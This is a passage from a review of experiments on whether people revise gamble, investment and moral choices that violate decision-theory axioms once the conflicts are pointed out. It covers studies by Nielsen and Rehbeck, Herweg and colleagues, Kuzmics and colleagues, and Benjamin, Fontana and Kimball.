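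revision rate = (*v* − *w*) / *v*.

Someone who broke a rule on all four questions that tested it and then repaired three of those violations has *v* = 1 and *w* = 0.25, so her rate is 75%. Someone who broke it once and repaired that violation has a rate of 100%, and the two people count equally.

By this measure, people still repaired more violations of real axioms than of control axioms overall. But when Bayle and colleagues looked at each axiom separately, the difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Under the original method, it was also significant for branch independence. They found no significant difference for independence in either the laboratory or the online data.

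Bayle and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that people regard violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. This is too strong for the consistency axiom. Participants changed their gambles in 79% of those violations and never dropped the axiom, which is about as clear as the evidence from this experiment could be. The difference from the control axiom, a rule telling people to reverse their own choice, was not significant because so few participants had accepted that rule and they had broken it only seven times. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison weak and call for a larger sample. The result is different for stochastic dominance, where the revision rate was low and the few people who had accepted the opposite rule repaired their violations at least as often.

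For their own experiment, Bayle and colleagues recruited 451 Americans through Prolific in March 2025, having announced their analysis in advance. The original questions compared a single choice between A and B with four different choices from three gambles. One odd answer could therefore count as four violations, and it was unclear which answer the person should change. Bayle and colleagues used different gambles for most of the questions, so that each conflict could be considered by itself.

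The main effect appeared again but was much smaller. People who had accepted and broken the axiom repaired an average of 21% of their violations by changing their gambles, compared with 7% for the control axiom. The laboratory participants had repaired 71% and 17% by the same measure. Less attentive participants probably account for some of the drop, since Nielsen and Rehbeck had also seen weaker effects online.

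The acceptance rates support that explanation. In the new experiment, 78% of participants accepted the axiom, but 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% must have accepted both. In the laboratory, only 12% had accepted the opposite. Half the participants in the new experiment agreed that choosing A from three options is a reason to give them B when there are two, so their agreement with the sensible version doesn't mean much either. It still matters that they repaired violations of the axiom three times as often as violations of its opposite. But this axiom, which concerns irrelevant alternatives, had been one of the most successful in the laboratory, and in the new experiment people did not change their gambles to fit it in about four fifths of violations.

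### Rejecting an axiom or failing to see how it applies

As with Humphrey and Kruse's readers, people who saw a conflict and changed nothing may have rejected the axiom or may not have understood how it applied to the gambles.

Stochastic dominance gives the best evidence of a failure to understand. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions offered these gambles:

- Gamble A: an 85% chance of $19, a 5% chance of $16 and a 10% chance of $2
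- Gamble B: a 90% chance of $19, a 5% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of $2

A looks good at first sight, because two of its three prizes are large, whereas two of B's are small. But suppose that each gamble is a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–10 | Tickets 11–15 | Tickets 16–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $2 | $2 | $16 | $19 |
| Gamble B | $2 | $3 | $19 | $19 |

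B pays at least as much as A on every ticket and more on ten of them. When only the probabilities matter, it is hard to think of any reason to prefer A. Yet 55 people who had accepted stochastic dominance chose A. After seeing the conflict, only 18 changed to B, while 12 dropped the axiom and 25 changed nothing. Participants liked this axiom more than any other when they considered it in the abstract, but were the least likely to change their gambles to follow it. It seems much more likely that they did not see how the rule applied than that they liked it in general and objected to it here.

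Other research on dominance supports this. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, describe a very similar pair of gambles, in which many undergraduates choose the worse one. They suggest that people might notice the problem if they compared each gamble with a simpler one in between. For the pair above, the simpler gamble would be a 90% chance of $19 and a 10% chance of $2. B is better than this because some of the $2 prizes become $3, and A is worse because some of the $19 prizes become $16. In their own experiment, violations of dominance became much less common over time, as one would expect of errors. *Dominance and transitivity* proposes that some cautious people look for a gamble that seems safe without comparing prizes across the two gambles.

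Bayle and colleagues apply their explanation for independence to all three complex axioms (stochastic dominance, independence and branch independence), which involve mixtures of outcomes. A person can check the other three axioms just by looking at which gamble she chose each time. If Bayle and colleagues are right, consultations would work better for simple conflicts, which people might have noticed by themselves, than for complicated ones, where they most need help.

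The laboratory data roughly fit the expected pattern. People left 41% to 49% of their conflicts with the three complex axioms unresolved, compared with 13% to 19% for the simple ones. But the questions differed in more than complexity. Bayle and colleagues point out that some questions offered gambles of similar value, where taste has more influence, while in others one gamble was clearly more attractive. And people changed their choice of gambles in more than half of the violations of branch independence, which is hardly simpler than independence.

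Independence is the harder case, because people can give a reason for breaking it. In one question, participants chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50. In another, they chose between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. Independence links these choices because each option in the second question is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option in the first. People have to see this to understand the conflict, and even then they may reply, as Allais did, that certainty is worth something extra.

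In Nielsen and Rehbeck, two of the three tests of independence included a sure prize. People changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 22 of 74 violations (30%) on those two tests, and in 11 of 22 (50%) on the test without a sure prize. One would expect this difference if some people kept their choices because they valued certainty, although the numbers are too small to settle the matter. But if they were rejecting independence for that reason, they should also have dropped the axiom more often when a sure prize was involved, and they dropped it in 15% of those violations and 18% of the others.

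Participants could drop the axiom with a click, so keeping both it and the gambles that break it would be a strange way to reject it. Some may have meant that the rule is right in general but not for these gambles. The payment scheme did not discourage this, because each answer on the screen had its own chance of being paid out and the rule would apply only to gambles that the person had not yet seen. She could keep her favourite gamble and still let the experimenters apply the rule elsewhere. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa and two colleagues that a person whose particular decision conflicts with a rule need not abandon either for good. The instructions did say to accept only rules that are always best, but people may not have taken this literally.

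Others were probably tired or not very interested. Participants faced six conflicts on average, and one had 22. They left 31% of conflicts alone the first time a given axiom came up and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate version of the experiment, where declining a rule cost $1, people accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. The share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%, too large a rise to be due to chance. The wish to revise was also not very strong to begin with. Before they saw any conflicts, participants in the main experiment could give up $1 for a better chance that their revised choices would count. Only 46% were willing to do so for even one axiom.

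The online results suggest that people who drop the independence axiom should be treated separately from people who leave the conflict unresolved. Participants who understood the instructions better were more likely to drop the axiom than to leave the conflict, and the same was true, less clearly, of those with higher reflection scores. So dropping the axiom looks more like a considered rejection, and leaving the conflict more like confusion or indifference. Bayle and colleagues offer both rejection and complexity as explanations for persistent violations of independence. But a person can't reject an argument she failed to follow, so the two explanations must apply to different people, and their data do not show how many people fall into each group.

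A follow-up question could help to show whether a participant who declines to revise her answers has rejected independence or missed the conflict. An experimenter could tell her that a spinner will give her a 25% chance to play, and ask her to decide in advance whether, if she gets to play, she would take $10 for certain or an 80% chance of $13.50. If she picks the $10, the experimenter could point out that she has just chosen a 25% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $13.50, the reverse of her earlier answer. If she says that the two situations feel different and explains why, she has understood independence and rejected it. If she is surprised, she had not seen the conflict when she first declined to revise.

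## Changing the display or adding commentary

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed all their laboratory participants the same kind of screen, so we cannot tell from their data whether another fair presentation would have led to different revisions. In two other experiments, Herweg and colleagues changed how the gambles appeared on the screen, and Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, gave different groups different commentary on the same bets.

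### Mistakes and deliberate violations in Bonn

Herweg and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of Bonn in November 2022 with 349 participants, mostly undergraduates. They kept Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages but tried to remove anything that might make the axioms look too attractive. They left out the control axioms, and they called each axiom a "choice assistant" because they worried that German students would feel obliged to obey a "rule". They illustrated each assistant with choices between flavours of ice cream.

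The experiment covered the axioms of stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a broader form of consistency, under which a person who prefers A to C should also prefer B to C if B pays the same amounts as A with the same probabilities. Participants made 20 choices between gambles and had two chances to break each axiom.

In the last stage, participants could revise all their decisions about the axioms and the choices that tested them, whether or not these conflicted. For each axiom, they saw whether they had accepted it, along with all the choices that bore on it. They also saw a short note with what they had chosen and what the assistant would have chosen, which didn't label anything inconsistent.

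Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and making all the relevant choices fit it. They classified it as intentional if she ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. They treated other combinations as unclear, such as accepting the axiom but continuing to break it.

Their main results come from the 237 people who could see which outcomes of the two gambles occurred together. Among violations that fitted one of the two definitions, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The published percentages imply 380 violations in total, counting each person once for each axiom she broke. Of these, 167 (44%) were intentional, 73 (19%) were mistakes and 140 (37%) fitted neither definition. Herweg and colleagues also report in their abstract that 52% of the people they could classify reject the axioms. That is 55 people, or 23%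 of the 237.

The definitions also treat inaction unevenly. A violation could count as a mistake only if the person changed her gambles, but it could count as intentional without any change if she had declined the axiom at the start. In about 71% of the intentional violations, the person had declined the axiom at the start. Some of these people were probably the principled objectors whom Humphrey and Kruse accused Nielsen and Rehbeck of leaving out, but others may have been tired. Herweg and colleagues acknowledge the worry about fatigue and point to the other 29%, in which people dropped an axiom they had accepted.

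### The same gambles with and without their joint outcomes

To pay out a gamble, the computer drew a number from 1 to 100. Most participants saw which numbers paid which amounts, as in this problem:

| Gamble | Numbers 1–18 | Numbers 19–38 | Numbers 39–80 | Numbers 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

A separate group of 112 people saw only how likely each amount was:

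| Gamble | Chance of €0 | Chance of €9 | Chance of €30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Gamble B | 42% | 38% | 20% |

A is obviously better when people see the probabilities, because it offers the same chance of €30 and a higher chance of €9. This is harder to see when the numbers are shown, and the last column gives people a reason to avoid A. If a person takes A and the computer draws 90, she gets nothing and knows that B would have paid her €30. If she takes B, the most she can miss out on is €21. According to regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, a person may reasonably take such regret into account.

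When people could see the numbers, 52% chose the worse gamble in at least one of two problems like this, but nobody did when they saw only the probabilities. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance question, by contrast, the better gamble was hard to see in a list of probabilities and obvious in a table of tickets, so neither format is always clearer.

The format also affected how often people broke the other axioms:

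| Axiom | Broke it, numbers shown | Broke it, probabilities only | Intentional, numbers shown | Intentional, probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 52% | 0% | 45% | No violations |
| Transitivity | 28% | 45% | 73% | 83% |
| Consistency | 40% | 27% | 75% | 71% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 47% | 91% | 87% |

*The last two columns give the intentional share of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify.*

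Hiding the numbers changed how many people broke an axiom much more than it changed the share of violations that were intentional, in the cases where this share could be compared. Herweg and colleagues conclude that the share does not depend on the display. But they could not make this comparison for stochastic dominance, where the display mattered most. Participants also reconsidered their choices in the same format as before, so those who picked Gamble B from the table of numbers decided whether to keep it without seeing the simple list of probabilities. Nobody picked B from that list, so many of them might have switched if they had seen it.

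Even a switch of that kind would not prove that the person's preferences depend on the explanation, because the two formats give her different facts about the gambles. Someone who wants to avoid regret faces a different decision once she knows which outcomes occur together.

A cleaner test is to present the same facts in two ways. Of the 237 people who could see the numbers, 122 saw them in columns and 115 saw a written list of which numbers paid what. Earlier experiments had found much weaker signs of regret with written lists. Herweg and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in their first choices or their revisions. This is mildly reassuring for the proposal, although a difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

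In Herweg and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper, people who saw columns were significantly more likely to end up accepting stochastic dominance, but the 2026 version finds no sign of a difference. The main shares of mistakes and intentional violations are the same in both versions. A 2023 conference abstract, *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that hiding the joint outcomes changed the number of violations, while the two formats that showed them did not differ systematically.

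### Why Bonn differed from Ohio

People in Bonn defended their violations much more often than Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants in Ohio, and the display does not explain the difference. In Bonn, 112 people saw only probabilities, the same format the Ohio students saw. In the 2024 version, Herweg and colleagues analysed this group in Nielsen and Rehbeck's way, counting only violations of axioms that people had accepted at the start. The group changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 11% of cases and dropped the axiom in 36%. For the same three axioms (transitivity, consistency and branch independence), the published Ohio figures work out at about 70% and 2%.

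Herweg and colleagues changed the gambles, the name for the axioms, the wording of the conflict and the number of choices people reviewed at once, and removed the control axioms. Any of these changes could have contributed to the gap, as could differences between the participants. But both procedures were accurate and neither put people under much pressure, so the gap is a reason not to treat the revisions from either laboratory as people's idealised preferences.

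The consistency results also cast doubt on the label "intentional". When people saw only probabilities, the two questions in each test of consistency were identical, so someone could break the axiom only by choosing a different gamble the second time. Yet 71% of the classifiable violations counted as intentional. Regret over particular numbers can't explain these choices, because people did not see the numbers. It seems more likely that many of them liked the two gambles about equally, or declined the assistant because they wanted to make their own decisions. They may have had nothing to correct, but that does not mean they rejected consistency as a principle.

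### Raiffa's coin

Kuzmics and colleagues used a variant of Ellsberg's problem. Box A held 49 white and 51 red balls. Box B held 100 balls, each green or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, could bet on white from Box A, or on green or yellow from Box B. A correct guess paid $10.

People who dislike unknown odds tend to bet on white. As in Ellsberg's original problem, no estimate of the unknown proportion justifies this, because either green or yellow must have at least a 50% chance.

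A student might reply that she has no idea which colour that is. In 1961, Howard Raiffa answered this kind of objection with a coin. She can bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If Box B contains *g* green balls, her chance of winning is

½ × *g*/100 + ½ × (100 − *g*)/100 = ½.

The unknown number cancels out, so the coin gives her a 50% chance whatever is in the box. That is better than the 49% chance from white.

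The argument assumes that she will stick to the result. Once the coin lands heads, she has a bet on green with unknown odds and may want to go back to white. In some sessions, Kuzmics and colleagues therefore offered the coin flip as a fourth bet, which committed students to the result. One of the students flipped a real coin after drawing the balls, and the experimenters set the bet to match the result. The other sessions had no such bet, and students who watched commentary first saw a video suggesting that they could imagine flipping a coin and follow the result.

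### Two accurate videos

Kuzmics and colleagues then used two videos that accurately describe what happens if a person follows the coin. The first starts from the ball. Whether the ball is green or yellow, the coin gives a 50% chance of winning. The second starts from the coin. If it lands heads, the student bets on green, and if it lands tails, she bets on yellow. Either way, her chance of winning is uncertain. Both videos include the 49% chance of winning with a bet on white, but no recommendation. An anonymous third party read the scripts so that students would not take them as hints from the experimenters.

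Each student bet only once, after watching whichever videos her group received. There are no choices before and after the commentary from the same person, so the evidence comes from comparing groups:

| Coin | Videos watched | People | Bet on white | Bet on green or yellow | Chose the coin bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 54 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Real | Ball first | 48 | 29% | 4% | 67% |
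| Real | Coin first | 44 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Real | Both | 56 | 23% | 21% | 55% |
| Imaginary | None | 58 | 45% | 55% | Not offered |
| Imaginary | Ball first | 44 | 27% | 73% | Not offered |
| Imaginary | Both | 60 | 58% | 42% | Not offered |

When the real coin bet was available, watching the ball-first video or both videos significantly changed what people chose. Kuzmics and colleagues argue that the videos must have changed how well people understood the problem, not their preferences, because the videos added nothing about the payoffs. If so, many students who saw no video were acting on an incomplete understanding, and some of their choices were mistakes. This is plausible for students who bet on white when they could have taken the coin bet, which gives a better chance of winning whatever is in Box B.

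The coin-first video helps separate the effect of Raiffa's argument from the effect of hearing more about the coin. With only the ball-first video, Kuzmics and colleagues might have credited the argument with the whole rise in the coin bet's share, from 26% to 67%. The share was also higher, at 41%, among people who saw only the video that stressed the coin bet's uncertain odds. That smaller rise could be due to chance, but it suggests some people may have chosen the coin simply because a video drew their attention to it.

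The results with an imaginary coin are harder to explain by better understanding alone. Of the people who saw only the ball-first video, 27% bet on white, compared with 58% of those who saw both videos. Kuzmics and colleagues do not test this difference, but a simple comparison suggests that it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the students attended separate sessions, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If the people who saw both videos understood the problem best, the ball-first video, though accurate, led many people away from the bet they would have made with a fuller explanation. If preferences form while people listen, neither figure measures what they preferred beforehand. In either case, an adviser who gave only one fair explanation could have recorded a different preference from one who gave both.

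Kuzmics and colleagues also argue that theories of ambiguity aversion, which allow for a dislike of unknown odds, have broader appeal on reflection than expected utility theory. The theories they consider permit betting on white when no coin bet is available, but not when one is. After both videos, 58% bet on white without the coin bet and 23% with it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they decided to test the difference only after seeing the data, and the rise from 45% to 58% when the coin was imaginary could be due to chance. The 23% who passed up the coin bet may also not have cared much, since an extra percentage point in the chance of winning $10 is worth ten cents.

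Some students may have had no firm preference for the videos to reveal. In the questionnaire afterwards, 17% of those in the sessions without a real coin bet said the videos had made their preference less clear, compared with 3% in the other sessions.

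## Savers reconsider inconsistent retirement investments

An adviser who wants to act on revised answers needs to know which option a person ends up preferring, but most of the experiments so far report only how often people became consistent. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) also recorded which way people revised, and used the answers to estimate how much investment risk people wanted. They asked 596 Cornell students (average age about 21) to choose between imaginary retirement investments, then showed them the conflicts among their choices and let them revise. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole process. Except where noted, the figures below come from these returning students and the 2021 revision of the paper.

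### One conflict as a student saw it

Every amount in the experiment was a yearly income from age 65. Students had to imagine that they had no other money, that medical insurance was free and that there was no inflation. In one version, they faced these decisions:

- At 35, the student chooses between a safe investment, A, which will pay $100,000 a year, and a risky one, B.
- B has a 50% chance of doing badly. If it does, she chooses at 50 between C, which pays $72,000 for certain, and D, an even chance of $52,000 or $108,000.
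- If B does well, she chooses at 50 between E, which pays $150,000 for certain, and F, an even chance of $108,000 or $225,000.

A plan such as BDE means taking B, then D after bad luck or E after good luck. On one screen, students chose between BDE and BDF drawn as two-step lotteries. On another, they saw only the final chances:

| Plan | $52,000 | $108,000 | $150,000 | $225,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
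| BDE | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| BDF | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |

The two screens offer the same incomes with the same probabilities, but 25% of students chose one particular plan on the two-step screen and 43% chose it on the other.

If a student's answers to two questions differed, she later saw both choices together. She read that she had chosen one plan in one question "but" the other plan in another, and had to say whether the situations were "different enough that it makes sense to have different choices". If she said yes, she gave a reason and kept both answers. If she said that the choices should be the same, she picked the one that better represented her preference, though she could still keep both answers or swap them. Before any change took effect, she saw a preview of her new choices and had to confirm them.

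This consultation was closer to neutral than most. Nobody told the student that large prizes mislead people or that she undervalued certainty, so the text did not steer her towards either plan.

### Mistakes, changes of mind and refusals

Each returning student faced about 17 such conflicts over the two sessions. Students made the two choices match in 46% of cases and kept both in 49%. In the other 5% they changed both, so the choices still conflicted, but in the opposite direction.

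Students who made their choices match also gave a reason. In 46% of these cases they said they had made a mistake at first, in 38% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted, and in 9% that some options were equally good. Students therefore called their first answer a mistake in only about a fifth of all conflicts. Benjamin and colleagues also count the 38% as support for the axioms, because they think deliberation helped these students understand their own preferences. Taken literally, though, this reply means that the experiment changed a preference. An adviser could still follow the new preference, but would have less reason to think the student had held it all along.

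When students kept a conflict, they said 57% of the time that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, and 25% of the time that some options were equally good. They gave the first reason in about 28% of all conflicts, more often than they called the difference a mistake. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a conflict that a student kept could come up again in a later round and be counted twice.

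Some of these defences are puzzling. In 805 cases, students chose differently when a lottery was shown in two steps than when only its final chances were shown, and kept both choices. In 54% of these cases, they said the situations were different enough to justify this, although the incomes and probabilities were identical. They may dislike risks that come in stages, or they may have picked the first sensible-looking reply on the list.

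The students also had circular preferences among the five possible plans. The experimenters asked them to rank the plans in the circle or tick a box to decline. They gave a ranking in 73% of 591 cases. A ranking cannot contain a circle, and the computer changed the earlier choices to match it, so anyone who ranked the plans automatically became consistent. Students averaged 1.1 circles out of a possible 3 at the start, 0.1 at the end of the first session, and 0.8 when they returned weeks later.

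In 46% of the 160 refusals to rank, the student explained that she did not know which option she preferred. In another 20%, the student said that she felt like "Ian Trantivi", a fictional game-show winner with circular preferences among three prizes. Those 32 replies are the study's clearest cases of people knowingly accepting circular preferences as their own.

### Independence in six small steps

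Earlier experiments left it unclear whether people who kept violating the independence axiom had rejected it or had not understood it. To avoid this problem, Benjamin and colleagues split the axiom into six smaller rules. Under each rule, a particular change in presentation should not change the choice. A person who obeys all six, along with transitivity and two technical conditions, obeys expected utility theory for decisions that unfold over time.

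The table shows how often students broke each rule, as a share of the times they could have broken it:

| What differed between the two screens | First answers | End of session 1 | Start of session 2 | End of session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A choice at 50 by itself, or with the rest of the tree in grey | 12.9% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| A choice at 50 once B's result is known, or in advance | 12.3% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
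| Advance choices for age 50 alone, or in a full plan that includes A or B | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| Choices step by step, or between whole plans | 24.1% | 14.5% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Whole plans in the tree, or the lotteries they lead to | 22.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 8.1% |
| Two-step lotteries, or final chances | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| All six rules | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |

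Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most violations in the first answers were mistakes. The exception is violations of the third rule in the table, under which a student's choices for age 50 should not depend on whether she also had to decide between A and B. Students broke this rule as often at the end as at the beginning. They suggest that some people may care about the safe income they turned down and judge later gains and losses against it. Benjamin and colleagues tested a simple model of this idea, which predicts that people who have given up A will take more risk at 50. The revised answers did not fit this prediction, because about as many of the differences were towards caution as towards risk.

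The counts in the original 2020 version suggest another explanation. When Benjamin and colleagues showed students a conflict with this rule, the students made their choices match 49% of the time, slightly more than the 46% for all conflicts. The rate of conflicts stayed steady because students kept creating new ones when they changed other answers. A student's full plan had to match both her separate choices for age 50 and her choices between whole plans, so changing it to match one set could create a conflict with the other. The steady rate is therefore weak evidence that students rejected the rule.

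Students more firmly defended the distinction between choosing in advance and choosing after B's result was known. When these choices conflicted, students made them match in only 30% of cases. In 75% of the 107 cases where they kept both, they said that the situations were different enough to justify different choices. One possible reason is that a student who decides for good and bad luck at the same time may want to balance a risk in one against safety in the other, but no longer has this reason once she knows which has happened.

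### Whether revision made people bolder

Economists often describe a person's attitude to risk with a single number, her relative risk aversion, written γ. In the standard formula, the utility of an income *c* is

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

or the logarithm of *c* if γ is exactly 1. The higher γ is, the smaller the safe income that a person would accept in place of a risky one. Suppose a student takes B and then plays safe at 50, which gives her an even chance of $72,000 or $150,000. The average is $111,000. If her γ is 0.7, the gamble is worth about $106,000 to her, so she should take it over the safe $100,000. At a γ of about 1.6 she is indifferent, and at 5 the gamble is worth only about $84,500.

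When one of two conflicting answers was clearly riskier, students who repaired the conflict kept the riskier answer about 60% of the time. On its face, this means that the consultation made students more willing to take risks, and that an adviser should put more of their savings into shares than their first answers suggested.

Benjamin and colleagues offer another interpretation, based on a model in which each answer depends on the student's γ and a random error. The estimate of the typical γ rose from about 0.7 at the start to just under 0.8 by the end of the second session, a change too small to distinguish from zero, but the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. With the incomes used, a student who made no errors would take the riskier option at each decision unless her γ was above roughly 1.6, 3.0 or 4.9, depending on the version she saw. Most students were well below these levels,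 so in the model their cautious answers were mainly errors, and fewer errors meant more risky choices.

This explanation fits the data, but it depends on a model that assumes everyone's real preferences obey expected utility theory, so a violation counts as an error even if the student defended it. The incomes also made it hard to detect small changes in the attitudes of students who were already willing to take risks. Benjamin and colleagues add that older savers might respond differently. They cite an earlier study of older Americans in which the middle 80% had a γ between 2.5 and 16.

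### What this would mean for investment advice

Financial advisers usually judge how cautious a client is compared with other people. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this is not enough to choose her investments, because a client who is bolder than average may still want few shares if most people are very cautious. To apply economic theory, the adviser needs her actual level of risk aversion, γ. The adviser can't look up a typical value either, because Irsova notes in a meta-analysis that dozens of studies have produced no consensus on one.

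If the model is right, the consultation would make almost no difference to the average recommendation. A rise in γ from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the value of the gamble above from about $106,000 to $105,300, and the student should still take it. The consultation would help by removing errors, because an adviser who relied on the students' first answers would mistake some errors for caution and recommend too few shares.

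The consultation could matter more for an individual client. Someone who picks BDF on one screen and BDE on the other has given her adviser conflicting answers about a large part of her retirement income. If she then says that BDF reflects her real preference, he can use that answer. If she keeps both choices, no single γ describes her, and he should be wary of any formula that needs one.

Benjamin and colleagues consider their procedure too long and complicated for real advice, and suggest developing a shorter version. They also think advisers might be able to assume transitivity, since nearly all the students' final choices were transitive. This seems premature, because most of the circular preferences returned between sessions and the ranking task could not produce any.

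### The assumption behind the advice

All of this assumes that revised answers are better evidence of a person's normative preferences than first answers are. Benjamin and colleagues define normative preferences as the choices a person would make after full deliberation and without cognitive error. They draw this standard from philosophical theories of well-being such as Peter Railton's, and they claim only that an hour at a computer brings people closer to it.

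They also limit the assumption to abstract choices that people make in a reflective state of mind. If a woman plans to save part of next month's pay but changes her mind when the money arrives, her later choice may reflect temptation. Even for abstract choices, they concede that better conditions may not produce better answers if some flaws remain. A student might think harder about the probabilities but still have no idea what it costs to live at 70, and become more confident in a poor choice.

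A direct test would compare people's revised answers with their later financial decisions. Benjamin and colleagues had no data on those decisions, so they relied on checks within the experiment.

### Checks for pressure and fatigue

About half of the pairs that students reconsidered already matched, and students made these matching pairs differ only 1.9% of the time. Being asked to reconsider therefore did not by itself lead students to change their answers. Several of the earlier experiments lacked such a comparison.

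However, it does not rule out a demand effect. A student who thought the experimenters wanted consistent answers would also have changed only the conflicting pairs. The matching pairs probably included most of the choices students felt sure about, so they don't show how often someone would change a doubtful answer on a second look.

Students could say that they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted. They gave this reason for 0.6% of the repairs and 2.6% of the conflicts they kept, whereas one would expect a higher rate among the repairs if pressure had caused them. Benjamin and colleagues put little weight on these reports, and they criticise two details of their own design. The word "but" in the description of a conflict hinted that the student had made an error, so they recommend "and" instead. The plans also had the same labels on every screen, so a student could see that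 she had picked BDE once and BDF once, and make the letters match without thinking about the incomes.

There is less evidence on fatigue. Returning students took an average of 64 minutes to complete the first session and 53 to complete the second, and a few who refused to rank plans complained of being tired. Dropping the fastest fifth of participants did not change the main estimates of risk aversion. The design also gave tired students a reason to keep their conflicts, because they faced one more question if they said the choices should differ and several if they made them match. Fatigue is therefore more likely to have reduced the number of repairs than increased it.

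### Whether the answers settled

Repeated rounds made students more consistent. The median number of conflicts fell from 6 in the first answers to 2 at the end of the first session and 1 at the end of the second. The share of students with no conflicts rose from 4% to 34%. Conflicts were still declining in the final rounds, so it is unclear where the process would have stopped.

A student could remove every conflict in both sessions and still finish with different preferences each time, so Benjamin and colleagues compared each student's choices across the two sessions. Students' initial choices matched 68% of the time and their final choices 72%, while random answers would have matched about 49% of the time. Most students faced different sums in the second session, which could justify some of the changes. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose only from 73% for initial choices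 to 78% for final ones.

Benjamin and colleagues take the increase as a sign that students were moving towards the same preferences in both sessions. The increase is small, considering that the first consultation had halved conflicts. Many of the final answers were not settled, since more than a fifth still differed from what the same person had decided a few weeks earlier about the same incomes.

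The figures also suggest that many of the original conflicts had little to do with presentation. Students who saw the same sums twice gave different first answers to the same question about 27% of the time, while their classmates' first answers conflicted across different screens 22% of the time. The first consultation and the weeks between sessions could account for some of the 27%, but ordinary wavering was clearly common.

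Students also didn't converge on the answers from one screen, but tended to keep their riskier answer, whichever screen it came from. When a student's riskier answer was to the two-step lottery, she adopted it for both screens 33% of the time and adopted her other answer 16% of the time. When her riskier answer came from the screen with the final chances, she adopted it for both 25% of the time and adopted the two-step answer 20% of the time. Benjamin and colleagues had expected revisions to favour the screen with the final chances, since it seemed the simplest for comparing whole plans. If most students had revised that way, an adviser could have used that screen and skipped the consultation.

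Some may have done so by following a rule of thumb. Of the 109 students whose choices could be checked for this, 19% took the option with the higher average income in at least 60 of their 68 final choices. No such simple rule explains the other students' choices.

Every student read the same wording, so the experiment cannot show whether another fair explanation would have led them to safer plans. An adviser could accurately tell a student who is undecided between BDE and BDF either that BDF puts $42,000 of a certain $150,000 a year at risk if B does well, or that it gives her an even chance of $75,000 more in that case.

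## Moral and social choices after a conflict is pointed out

The bettors and savers in the earlier experiments were choosing for themselves. When a choice affects other people, a person may think it has a right answer, which could make her more eager to resolve a conflict between her answers. She may also care more about each answer than about any rule that connects them.

*Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, a post about what counts as a preference, gives an invented example. Bob thinks that a homeless man who steals $1,000 should go to prison for ten years. Later, having forgotten this answer, he says that a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000 should get five. The post predicts that if someone showed Bob both answers, he would probably admit to prejudice and give the bigger thief the longer sentence. But he could do this by raising the manager's sentence or by cutting the homeless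 man's. He might also defend his answers, perhaps by assuming, as one commenter did, that the homeless man would use violence and the manager would not.

### Philosophers and irrelevant details

Professional philosophers should be better than most people at noticing such conflicts without help. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

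Participants rated two versions of the trolley problem, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the Switch case, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other case, someone saves the five by either pushing a hiker (Push) or pulling a lever that drops a person (Drop) into the boxcar's path.

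Switch averaged 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. As a result, 45% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating if they read Push first, but only 24% did if they read Switch first. Rating the two cases the same is defensible, and so is rating Push as worse. The Doctrine of the Double Effect would justify the second view, because it holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. But it is hard to see why the order in which people read the cases should affect whether they rate them the same.

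Participants then read about a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described in terms of deaths. Among those who read this kind of problem first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble in the deaths version, compared with 32% in the version about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

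Each participant also faced a similar problem about a nuclear accident, with the opposite wording. Choices were closer to an even split in whichever problem came second. Perhaps some people noticed the similarity and repeated their first answer. If so, they made themselves consistent without prompting, but which programme they favoured depended on the wording they read first.

One defence of the philosophers is that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would make the safe programme more attractive when worded that way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second problem as in the first, and less effect on experts, who knew the numbers were meant to be exact.

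### An instruction to reflect

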